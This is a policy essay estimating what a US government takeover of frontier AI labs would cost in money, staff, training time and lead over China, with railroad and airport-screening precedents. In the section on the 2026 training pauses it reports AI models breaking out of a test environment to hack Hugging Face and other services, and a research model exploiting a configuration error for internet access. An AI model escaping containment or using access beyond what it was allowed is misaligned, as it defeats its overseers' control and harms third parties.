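Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. A project that stopped selling would save the roughly 19 cents spent on fees and marketing but would still pay for the chips, so it would lose about 81 cents of each dollar. At the October revenue run rate of $81 billion, that is about $66 billion a year.

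Anthropic's own cash could cover the gap for a while. If the government inherited about $200 billion, it could pay the next year's computing bills without any revenue. But Tom's Hardware expects the five largest deals to average $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. At that rate, the money would last about two years, or less after salaries. If the government had taken only the control shares, it would be spending the company's cash on a project that earned the other shareholders nothing, and they would add that to their claim.

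The project could avoid most of this loss by continuing to sell, but it would give up the three months. It might still lose customers who distrusted a government supplier. They can leave at any time, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

### Lenders, builders and the companies left private

Anthropic's suppliers would be at risk if the government took its weights and staff but not the company itself. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports the company's warning that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others and make its debts fall due early. A missed payment to one cloud company could let other creditors demand their money immediately. A data-center builder that had borrowed against Anthropic's rent might then miss payments to its own bank, and the Treasury would probably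 owe the builder nothing under the *Omnia* ruling.

Some of these debts are already moving to outside lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion, which its arrangers were dividing among several lenders. The lenders' losses would depend on whether somebody else wanted the chips. While chips are scarce, Amazon or Google could rent Anthropic's share to another customer, perhaps the government project itself. A smaller company with a half-finished building designed for one tenant would have more trouble finding a replacement. Even if the government honored every existing contract, lenders might charge more for the next building or refuse to finance it. The shortage would show up a year or two later, when the project needed the building.

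Companies the government didn't take could gain or lose investment. If a federal lab stopped selling Claude, Meta and Microsoft would pick up customers and might build more data centers to serve them. Investment would then shift between companies without falling much. But their investors would also ask whether the government would take those companies next. If the government took every lab whose models passed a certain level of capability, companies just below that level would have a reason to stay there, and venture capitalists would have less reason to back a start-up that hoped to reach the frontier.

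Officials could limit this fear by announcing which companies they would leave alone, but investors who know how much governments have taken recently might not believe them. Dolan cites the historian Nicholas Mulder, who counts half a trillion dollars of assets that governments worldwide have taken since 2020, in the first such surge since the 1970s.

### Whether a guarantee could keep private money coming

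Supporters of a takeover can reply that the state could attract capital by guaranteeing repayment. If Anthropic's lenders want 8.5 percent and the Treasury can borrow at about 4 percent, a federal guarantee might save up to $4.5 billion a year on every $100 billion borrowed. It would also help builders whose banks doubted that an AI lab could pay rent for fifteen years.

The US government has replaced private investment before. During the Second World War, the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, spent about $7 billion on factories that private companies then ran. Many manufacturers didn't want to pay for the plants themselves because they expected demand to collapse when the war ended. After the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, they kept borrowing cheaply because the Treasury backed them, but their shareholders lost nearly everything.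 A government guarantee can therefore keep lenders after a takeover without bringing back equity investors. That may be enough for data centers, which builders can finance largely with debt, but it wouldn't help a start-up that has no assets to borrow against.

Congress would have to agree to any loan guarantee first, because under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 an agency generally needs an appropriation to cover a guarantee's expected cost before offering it. Guarantees were already politically difficult in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop the company's borrowing. She withdrew the remark, Altman said OpenAI didn't want guarantees for its data centers, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout. Lawmakers might find it easier to guarantee the debts of a project the government owned, but taxpayers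 would then bear the loss if the builders put up more data centers than the project could use.

Lenders would also need a promise that the next president couldn't cancel, and a signed contract would be much safer than an announcement. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them. The guarantee would have to cover existing leases as well as new ones. Otherwise, suppliers would spend the first months trying to get out of contracts they no longer trusted.

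Argentina's experience suggests that a government can bring investors back after a seizure if it offers them financial incentives. In 2012 Argentina took 51 percent of the oil company YPF from Repsol, a Spanish firm. The next year Chevron agreed to invest $1.24 billion in a shale project with YPF, after Argentina had offered large investors the right to sell part of their oil abroad free of export tax. Repsol accepted $5 billion in government bonds as compensation in 2014, about half of what it had asked for. An American project would start with better courts and cheaper credit, but it would need far more money than Chevron committed, and within months.

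## What would happen to training runs and computing capacity

An interrupted training run would slow a government project immediately, while a drop in private investment would take a year or two to slow it. The interruption itself might cause very little delay, because labs routinely stop and restart runs. Longer delays would come from whatever prevented a restart, such as a canceled lease, a missing approval or a move to a secure building.

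### How a run stops and restarts

A lab trains a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, which can take months, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, and each step slightly changes its weights. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing faulty software, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The lab then tests the model and prepares it for customers.

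Throughout training, the lab saves checkpoints so that it can resume the run if it is interrupted. A full checkpoint holds the weights, the running totals that determine how far each weight will move next, and the run's place in the training data. Saving one takes little time because the chips copy their memory to ordinary computer memory nearby, then resume training while the system writes the copy to permanent storage, according to *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025). The Chinese lab DeepSeek typically saved a checkpoint every five minutes, so it lost only the last five minutes of progress when hardware failed (*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, 2024).

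Labs need checkpoints because large clusters often break down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, but the cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

Meta has since improved on that record. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97 percent useful training time on about 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, something failed every 18 minutes and restarting the whole cluster took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44 percent of the time for training. Meta raised this to 80 percent by restarting only the group of GPUs that contained the fault while the others kept running.

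A planned stop for a takeover should destroy almost no finished work, because the engineers could save a checkpoint and restart from it whenever the new managers allowed. They could also move the checkpoint quickly. At 14 bytes per weight, a common figure during training, a model with two trillion weights would need about 28 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under 40 minutes.

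Restarting is harder if the people who understand the run have left. Meta's software handled most failures automatically, but engineers often had to investigate numerical errors, in which a faulty machine silently produces wrong results. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, only 32 of two trillion values were corrupted. A less experienced team might miss such an error for weeks and then have to return to a much older checkpoint. If many engineers were about to resign, the project might lose less by stopping the run than by letting it continue with nobody qualified to watch it.

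### What idle chips cost

The cost of leaving a cluster idle is easy to calculate:

daily cost = number of chips × hourly price per chip × 24

If a project rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for a day costs $4.8 million. Anthropic's computing payments are much larger, at $70.7 billion for the coming year, or about $194 million a day. If research and other internal work take up two-thirds of that, stopping all of that work would waste about $128 million a day, or $5.4 billion over six weeks.

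That is only about 0.3 percent of what the government might have to pay for Anthropic's shares, and it is the cost if every research chip stood idle, though engineers could use many of them for small experiments or to serve customers. The lost time matters more, because a project that gained eight months by pooling three labs' chips would lose a quarter of that gain if its main run stopped for two months, even if Congress paid the rent in full.

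### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, which gives some idea of how an interruption affects a lab. OpenAI first paused training after its models carried out an attack in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services.

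OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI began by stopping its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each job before letting it resume.

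The large run restarted on August 28, more than five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the safety work delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its new flagship model. The company still began releasing Astra on September 3, because the large run was for future versions. A lab can therefore keep releasing models for a while after its most important training stops, and outsiders may not see the full delay until the next generation is late.

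The second pause was broader but shorter. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Its engineers then had teams of AI agents try to escape the research systems and fixed the flaws the agents found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause also covered the company's internal use of these models.

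Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that that pause has ended, but that OpenAI expects to need others. OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety standards, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The eleven lost days probably explain only a small part of that delay.

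Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. It then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that no incident prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment.

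Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, during the delay, so any effect on releases would appear in 2027. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued and should recover part of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. It still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company also described the delay in its S-1, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

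The companies chose these pauses and decided what to stop, so other useful work continued. They also kept their staff, managers and chips. A takeover would have fewer of these advantages, so two to six weeks is a reasonable estimate for a well-run interruption but a low one for a hostile takeover.

The government could still reduce the damage by taking over a lab between two large training runs, when there would be little to interrupt. A government project would also require some of the security work that OpenAI and Anthropic did during their pauses, so a takeover in 2027 might need less additional security work than one in 2025 would have.

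### Leases and shared chips

A change-of-control clause lets one side end or renegotiate a contract when the other side gets a new owner. If a lab's cloud contracts contain such clauses, a takeover could put its computing power at risk on the first day. Without them, the contracts would probably survive if the government took the lab's shares, because the lab would remain the same legal company. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that a merger hadn't transferred a company's contracts to anyone else, because the company survived as a subsidiary of the buyer.

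If the government took only the weights and code, it would need new leases for computing capacity or the cloud companies' consent to take over the existing ones. Taking only the control shares might also require new leases or consent, because many change-of-control clauses apply when someone new gains the power to appoint most of the directors, even if most of the stock does not change hands.

SpaceX might not need such a clause, because its original agreement with Anthropic let either side leave with 90 days' notice. Once SpaceX delivers all the promised capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $37 billion a year, roughly half of the computing payments due in the twelve months after September. If losing SpaceX's clusters halved its computing power, the lab would fall about five months behind the trend of fivefold annual growth, which would cancel more than half of the gain from merging three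 labs.

Suppliers would have reasons to stay, since few other tenants could pay as much as a frontier lab. They would be more likely to threaten to leave, as a way to get a higher price or a federal guarantee, than to actually leave. But a supplier that also owned a rival lab might prefer to have its chips back. Officials could use the Defense Production Act to order a cloud company to keep its machines available to the project, though the company would probably challenge the order.

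Chips that serve paying customers create a different problem because labs can move them between research and commercial use as demand changes. Research and commercial systems may therefore share storage, networks and software.

A project that wanted to keep its models secret would have to separate these systems. OpenAI did some of this in August when it removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. Deciding which models to sell would be harder. A lab serves customers from copies of the weights in data centers around the world, and a spy could steal the newest model from the least secure of them. The project could sell only older models and keep the newest ones inside the secure site, which would protect its research but probably reduce its revenue.

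### Approval by new managers

A training run may have to wait for approval even when it has chips, staff and a good checkpoint. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. The project would also have to make a formal case that its work was safe before each new stage of development. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency halt.

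The first approval would probably take the longest, because Congress would have to create the board and somebody would have to appoint its members and write its rules. If the government seized a lab before the board was in place, officials might let the current run continue under the old rules, or they might stop it because no official would want to be responsible for an accident in the first week. The government could avoid this delay by appointing a temporary board before the transfer.

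The number of later reviews would depend on how often the project had to report. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective computing power (which also counts improvements in methods) doubled, while Anthropic's used a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. If training runs grew fivefold a year, the doubling rule would require at least two reviews a year. With two reviews that each stopped training for four weeks, the project would lose eight weeks of training a year.

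Private labs face some of the same delays. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make its successors more capable, according to Tech Trenches, and wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. If Congress agreed, a government project would lose less time relative to private labs. An official with no stake in a lab's sales might approve a run faster than a company worried about lawsuits, though an official who feared blame for an accident would probably be slower.

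### Moving to a secure site

RAND, a research organization that advises the government, described five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They range from defenses that should stop amateurs to defenses that should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that private labs may be unable to reach the highest level without the government's help.

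RAND's levels describe how hard a model would be to steal, so they can't be converted directly into a research slowdown. One relevant figure comes from OpenAI, which estimates that its new system for monitoring its models' actions adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. If this applied to everything a project did, the project would fall behind by ln 1.2 / ln 5 of a year, or about six weeks. Six weeks is probably too high for computing power alone, because the system monitors models while they act, and pretraining involves little of that.

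The loss of researchers' time could be larger. On an isolated network, an engineer can't download software or ask a colleague elsewhere to look at a problem. If an inspector has to check results before they leave a sealed room, a task that took an hour may take a day. Labs already accept some of these restrictions, as OpenAI did when it blocked internet access in October. The extra delay at a federal site would therefore depend on how strict the labs' own restrictions already were at the time of the takeover. Waiting for security clearances would add to the delay if the site opened before enough staff had them.

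Moving training runs to a government project could take from weeks to years. OpenAI needed more than five weeks to make its systems safe enough for its largest run, working with its own engineers in data centers it already used. In August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new secure environments. A government could similarly add guards and new networks to an existing data center. xAI assembled Colossus in four months, but that would be a very optimistic schedule for a new government data center, and a large new power plant could take five years.

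New machines also tend to be less reliable. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how Spanish researchers trained language models on a cluster that had not yet gone into regular service. Faulty GPUs were more likely as a result, and training had to stop for maintenance and performance tests. Their models were small by frontier standards, and a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips would have many more parts to test.

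The government could keep training going while it builds a secure site by letting the labs finish their current runs in their old data centers. The next run would start at the secure site, and the only time lost would be the weeks needed to test the new machines. But this would leave the weights exposed to spies for another year or more, which would be hard to accept if the government took over the labs mainly to prevent theft. There is also a risk that a government that wanted speed would never move training to the secure site.

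### Merging the labs' systems

Engineers would have to make several labs' chips work together before one training run could use them all. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, while OpenAI and xAI rely mostly on Nvidia's. Anthropic uses both, along with chips from Amazon. Even after engineers have adapted the software, small differences in how chips round numbers can make a run unstable, and finding the cause can take days.

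Distance makes this worse. Salpekar and colleagues report that messages between racks in the same zone took 7 times as long as messages within one rack, and messages between nearby buildings took 30 times as long. Meta therefore keeps each group of chips that work closely together in one building or part of one, and sends less urgent updates between buildings. It also wrote its own version of Nvidia's communication software. Even so, the time needed to connect all the chips at the start of a run grew from 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta did this as one company with one kind of chip in neighboring buildings, while a merged project would have to do it with several kinds of chips in different states.

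The project also couldn't combine the labs' half-finished models if they had different structures. OpenAI's next run, for example, couldn't start from an Anthropic checkpoint. The project would have to choose one model and abandon the rest, finish all of them separately, or start again. It could still transfer some of what one model had learned to another by training the second on the first's answers, a method called distillation.

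Methods would be easier to share than models, but researchers would first have to agree on which methods to use. Each lab has its own way of preparing data, testing ideas and deciding that a training run has gone wrong. A technique that works in one lab's system may fail in another's, and testing it there would use computing capacity. Researchers who have spent years on one approach also tend to defend it, especially if their jobs depend on the decision.

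AI models could shorten some of this work. They already write most of Anthropic's code, and adapting working software to a different kind of chip is a well-defined task with clear tests. They would help less in deciding which lab's methods to keep. A project could also avoid much of the work by giving each lab's chips a separate task, such as pretraining on Nvidia chips and experiments on TPUs, but it would then gain less from pooling the chips.

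### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

In the closest comparable merger, Google combined its two large AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, in 2023. It had owned DeepMind since 2014 but kept it separate from Brain. Under competitive pressure from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google announced the merger on April 20 and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the new group, Google DeepMind. The group's first major joint model, Gemini 1.0, came out seven and a half months later, on December 6. The largest version, Gemini Ultra, reached the public in February 2024.

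Not all of those months were lost, because a new frontier model takes months to train anyway and the two groups had reportedly begun working on Gemini before the announcement. Three weeks after the merger, Google released PaLM 2, which was already in development. Gemini came seven months after PaLM 2, a shorter gap than the 13 months between PaLM and PaLM 2. The merger evidently didn't halt Google's work, although nobody can know whether Gemini would have arrived sooner without it.

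But Google had advantages that a government would lack. Both groups belonged to the same company, used its chips and shared much of its software. Their staff kept their employer and stock, and nobody needed a court's permission or a security clearance. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have competed for years with different chips, code and owners, so a forced merger would probably take more than seven and a half months to produce its first joint model. The government could copy Google by letting each lab finish the model it was already training and combining the labs' chips only for the next one.

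## Whether the one-time costs would outweigh the gain in speed

Nobody can say how much time Google lost by merging its two AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind. The time lost in a government takeover of the frontier labs would be just as hard to measure, because the private labs would no longer exist for comparison. Simple arithmetic can still show how much lost time would cancel the gain in speed, and how long the project would need to make up a given loss.

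### The break-even time

Measure progress in months of private-lab work, so that one month of progress is what the labs would have achieved in a month if the government had left them alone. Let *L* be the progress lost in the transition, and *g* the pooling gain. (The earlier formula for pooled chips used *g* for yearly growth.) Let *s* be the project's later speed relative to the private labs, so a project with *s* = 1.25 makes 15 months of progress a year. After the transition, the project is *L* − *g* months behind and catches up by *s* − 1 months every month:

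break-even time = (*L* − *g*) / (*s* − 1)

All the inputs here are illustrative. The formula also assumes the whole loss occurs on the first day, so if the transition takes a year, the project breaks even a year later than calculated.

Suppose the transition sets work back six months, the labs' chips stay separate, and the project then runs 25 percent faster than the labs would have. It would make up the lost time in 24 months, or in 12 if it ran 50 percent faster. If the transition set work back nine months, pooling the chips recovered five of those months, and the project ran 10 percent faster, making up the rest would take 40 months. A takeover in early 2027 would then break even in the middle of 2030, under the next president.

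| Net loss (*L* − *g*) | *s* = 1 or less | *s* = 1.1 | *s* = 1.25 | *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Never | 20 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Never | 40 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | Never | 60 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | Never | 90 months | 36 months | 18 months |

If *L* exceeds *g* and the project is no faster than the labs were, it never catches up. At *s* = 1 it stays behind by the same amount, and below 1 it falls further behind every month. A project slower than the labs can still start out ahead if pooling gains more time than the transition loses. With *L* = 4, *g* = 8 and *s* = 0.9, it would begin four months ahead and lose that lead after 40 months.

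An *s* of 1.25 would be hard to reach. If all the extra speed came from computing power, the project's largest training runs would have to grow about 7.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the private labs. An *s* of 1.5 would take elevenfold growth. Whatever the value of *s*, making up six lost months this way would eventually take 2.2 times the computing power the labs would have had, and pooling could provide that increase only once. Shared methods and less duplicated work could provide some of the speed with less additional computing power, but nobody has measured how much.

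Resignations can affect both *L* and *s*. Suppose departures cut research output by a fifth at a project that would run at 1.25 with a full staff. If the project hires equally good people within six months, it loses about a month and a half of progress, which adds to *L*. If it can never replace them, its speed falls to 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 and it never makes up its other losses. A permanent loss of 12 percent would reduce *s* to 1.1 and lengthen the 24-month case to 60 months. Spending a lot to keep researchers could therefore be worthwhile for a government, even if it had no trouble restarting the training runs.

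### The lead over China

The break-even time compares the project with what private labs would have done. Advocates who want a government project in order to beat China also need to know whether China would catch up in the meantime. If taking over all the leading labs delays their work by longer than the American lead, the nearest rival catches up before the project has gained anything. Pooling the labs' resources wouldn't prevent this, because it helps only after engineers have made the labs' systems work together.

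The most careful estimates of the lead come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. It gives American and Chinese models the same tasks, estimates each model's overall ability from the tasks it solves, and determines when American models reached the level of the best Chinese one. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, on tests of cybersecurity, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap appeared to be about two months. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, so developers had less chance to prepare for them.

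The gap was smaller by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched overall an OpenAI model released the previous December, and matched on cybersecurity an Anthropic model released in February. That implies a gap of about six months overall and four months on cybersecurity.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then seemed to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the model had beaten the best American models at front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Which result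 matters more depends on what the government wants the lead for, and a government worried about cyberweapons would give little weight to the coding result.

Several widely quoted figures compare scores instead of dates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining gap at 2.7 percent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3 percent in October, based on the LiveBench test.

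A small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay, because strong models all score near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's spring results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of math problems, but on a private test of translating software into other programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

Other estimates use months but compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a wider gap for cybersecurity alone. These figures are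 a rough guide to China's position because many of the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. They may also be too low, because *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost half compared with private ones.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation held Chinese labs back.

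Four to nine months is therefore a reasonable range, with seven as a middle value. These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. American labs have held back some of their strongest models this year, so their actual lead may be longer, unless Chinese labs are also holding models back or have already stolen the American ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats how to measure the lead as an unsolved research question for any American national project.

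If the United States led China by seven months, a transition that delayed American work by six months would leave it one month ahead. If the lead were four months, the same delay would put the United States two months behind, and a project that then ran 25 percent faster than its Chinese rivals would need eight months to catch up.

The country may also want to use its lead for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If a takeover used up five months of the seven-month lead, the project could spend only two on extra testing before China caught up. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A government that always wanted a larger lead would consider the delay from any transition too long.

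### What would change the result

Automated research would reduce the damage from resignations, but each lost week would mean more lost progress. AI progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

Suppose a takeover today would stop training for two months and also lose four months' worth of staff output. If automation later doubled the pace of research, the same two-month stop in training would set research back by four months at today's pace. The staff losses would double to eight months but shrink to two if AI could cover three-quarters of them, so the total would still be six months. Waiting for automation therefore helps only if the labs become less dependent on their staff faster than their research speeds up, or if the government learns to move a training run without stopping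 it.

The labs could also lose a lot of progress before any conversion begins. If a year of debate in Congress made them 15 percent less productive, the country would lose 1.8 months of progress. If the bill had a 30 percent chance of passing, the project would have to gain six months, net of later losses, for the expected gain to offset the loss from the debate. A shorter debate or an early promise to pay owners and staff in full would reduce this loss.

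Taking one lab would put less of the American lead at risk than taking them all. The other labs would keep working, and since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, the best American model would be at most slightly worse. But the project would have no other lab's chips to pool and would still face competitors. Taking every lab and pooling their chips could gain up to eight months, but would leave no private lab to preserve the lead if the transition went badly. Taking the labs one at a time might combine the drawbacks of both, because the gain would arrive late and staff at the remaining labs would expect throughout to be next.

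The one-time costs also depend on which lab the government chooses. jhallard sorts labs by their capability and their willingness to work with the government, and assumes that no lab yet scores high on both. The government can force an unwilling leading lab to cooperate, or build up a willing lab that lags behind. A willing lab would lose fewer staff and bring fewer lawsuits, but it might struggle to use methods designed for a different kind of model. A lab that started six months behind would have to make up those months before the government gained anything, so *L* should include them too.

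A slower rival would give the project more time. If Chinese labs worked at three-quarters of their normal pace during a year-long transition, the United States could lose three more months without losing its lead. But a takeover might speed China up if Beijing centralized its own research in response, or if American clearance rules sent Chinese-born researchers home. So far, few of these researchers have wanted to leave. Qian cites a study in which 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still doing so in 2025, and reports that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much. But those researchers could keep doing frontier work in the United States, which a project closed to noncitizens would not allow.

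American labs might slow down as well, which would make a government project look faster even if its own pace didn't change. If a new law stopped each private lab from training for two months a year, the labs would work at 83 percent of their present pace, and a project that kept to the present pace would have an *s* of 1.2. But the project could keep that pace only by skipping the safety work that the law required of everyone else, and being faster than American labs would not help it against China if China's pace stayed the same.

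### A cooperative and a hostile takeover

In the cooperative case, Congress has authorized the takeover and the owners have accepted an offer. Staff keep their managers, offices and vesting schedules, and the labs finish their current training runs before moving to secure sites. In the hostile case, the government takes the labs despite the owners' objections under a disputed law, moves training immediately and assigns many researchers to work they oppose. The ranges below are judgments based on the evidence about staff, courts, investment and training runs.

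| Months of progress lost | Cooperative | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.5–1 | 2–6 |
| Courts | 0 | 0–3 |
| Investment, first year only | 0–0.5 | 1–2 |
| Training and computing capacity | 0.5–1.5 | 2–5 |
| Total | 1–3 | 5–16 |
| Total if a quarter of the delay overlaps | about 1–2 | about 4–12 |

The cooperative staff figure assumes that an extra 5 to 10 percent of employees leave and that the project needs a year to replace them. The low hostile figure uses Kim's 34 percent, minus the 9 percent of engineers who would have left anyway. Both figures assume that AI covers about a quarter of the missing work. The high figure allows for departures concentrated in a few critical teams, and for staff who stay but have to wait for clearances.

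A court order that froze the transfer for five or six months would not stop all research, but if the labs worked at half speed during the freeze, they would lose up to three months of progress. The worst-case investment figure is based on training runs growing fourfold instead of fivefold for a year. The cooperative range for training matches the planned pauses of two to six weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic. The hostile range also includes a move to new machines and, at its upper end, the loss of a major computing supplier.

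The cooperative total leaves out the time lost to merging the labs. If the government kept them separate, it would lose only a month or two but gain nothing from pooling. At *s* = 1.1, it would break even in 10 to 20 months. If it merged them, combining systems and choosing methods might raise the loss to between three and five months, while pooling would gain about five. The project would end up level with the private labs or up to two months ahead, and could cost trillions of dollars. If every chip could work on the same run, pooling would gain eight months and the project would be three to five months ahead. A lasting drop in speed could wipe out these modest advantages, but the United States would probably keep its lead over China throughout.

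In the hostile case, the one-time costs would outweigh the gain in speed on most assumptions. If the project lost eight months and gained only two from pooling, because suppliers left and the remaining chips were hard to combine, it would need five years to break even at *s* = 1.1. But *s* would more likely be 1 or less, because resentful staff and strict security would continue to slow the project down, and it would then never break even. An eight-month loss would also cancel a seven-month lead over China. The project would come out ahead only at the favorable end, where it would lose four months and gain five.

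The hostile range is much wider than the cooperative one mainly because nobody knows how many of the most important researchers would leave. A government could learn something about this before acting, for example by offering the labs' staff voluntary contracts for a smaller national project and seeing who signed.

### The railroads, 1917–1920

The United States has taken over a whole industry quickly before. In late 1917, during the First World War, freight backed up so badly at the eastern ports that loaded railcars sat waiting for ships, and factories ran short of coal. The private railroads had tried to coordinate, but antitrust law limited how far they could go. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads on December 28, using a power Congress had granted in August 1916.

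The government rented the railroads instead of buying them. Congress guaranteed each company a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, a total of about $900 million a year for the whole industry. The companies therefore had little reason to fight the takeover itself. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, ran the system and relied on the railroads' own staff. In May 1918 he removed the company presidents from day-to-day control, but most of the federal managers who replaced them came from the same railroads.

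McAdoo pooled freight cars and terminals, and sent goods by the most direct route, whichever company owned the track. The worst congestion had cleared by late spring, about five months after the takeover, although the end of a severe winter also helped. The railroads carried slightly more freight in 1918 than in 1917.

The railroad case suggests that a cooperative takeover need not stop an industry's work. It also shows that pooling can bring benefits within months, but under easier conditions than an AI project would have. Railroads already exchanged freight cars that ran on the same track, whereas the labs use different kinds of chips. Private operation was also visibly failing in 1917, so the government had little progress to lose. A lab takeover in 2027 would interrupt companies that were advancing quickly.

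The federal government lost more than $1 billion in the 26 months it ran the railroads, largely because wages and other costs rose faster than the rates it charged. The companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920, and argued with the government for years about how well it had maintained them. A lab's owners would probably have a similar dispute over whether the AI model the government returned was competitive.

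### Airport screening, 2001–2002

Federalizing airport security after the September 11 attacks was closer to starting over. Private companies had screened passengers under contract to the airlines. On November 19, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration and gave it one year to put federal screeners in more than 400 airports.

The agency met that deadline. It hired over 50,000 people from more than 1.7 million applicants. Congress had exempted it from the usual civil-service rules on pay and working conditions, an exemption an AI project would also need. But its contract with NCS Pearson, which handled recruitment, grew from $104 million to about $740 million in less than a year. Congress also had to give some airports more time to install luggage-screening machines.

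In its haste, the agency also put many screeners to work before finishing their background checks, and by mid-2003 it had dismissed more than 1,200 of them over what the checks revealed. An AI project that let people start on interim clearances would run the same risk, and one bad hire could copy a model's weights.

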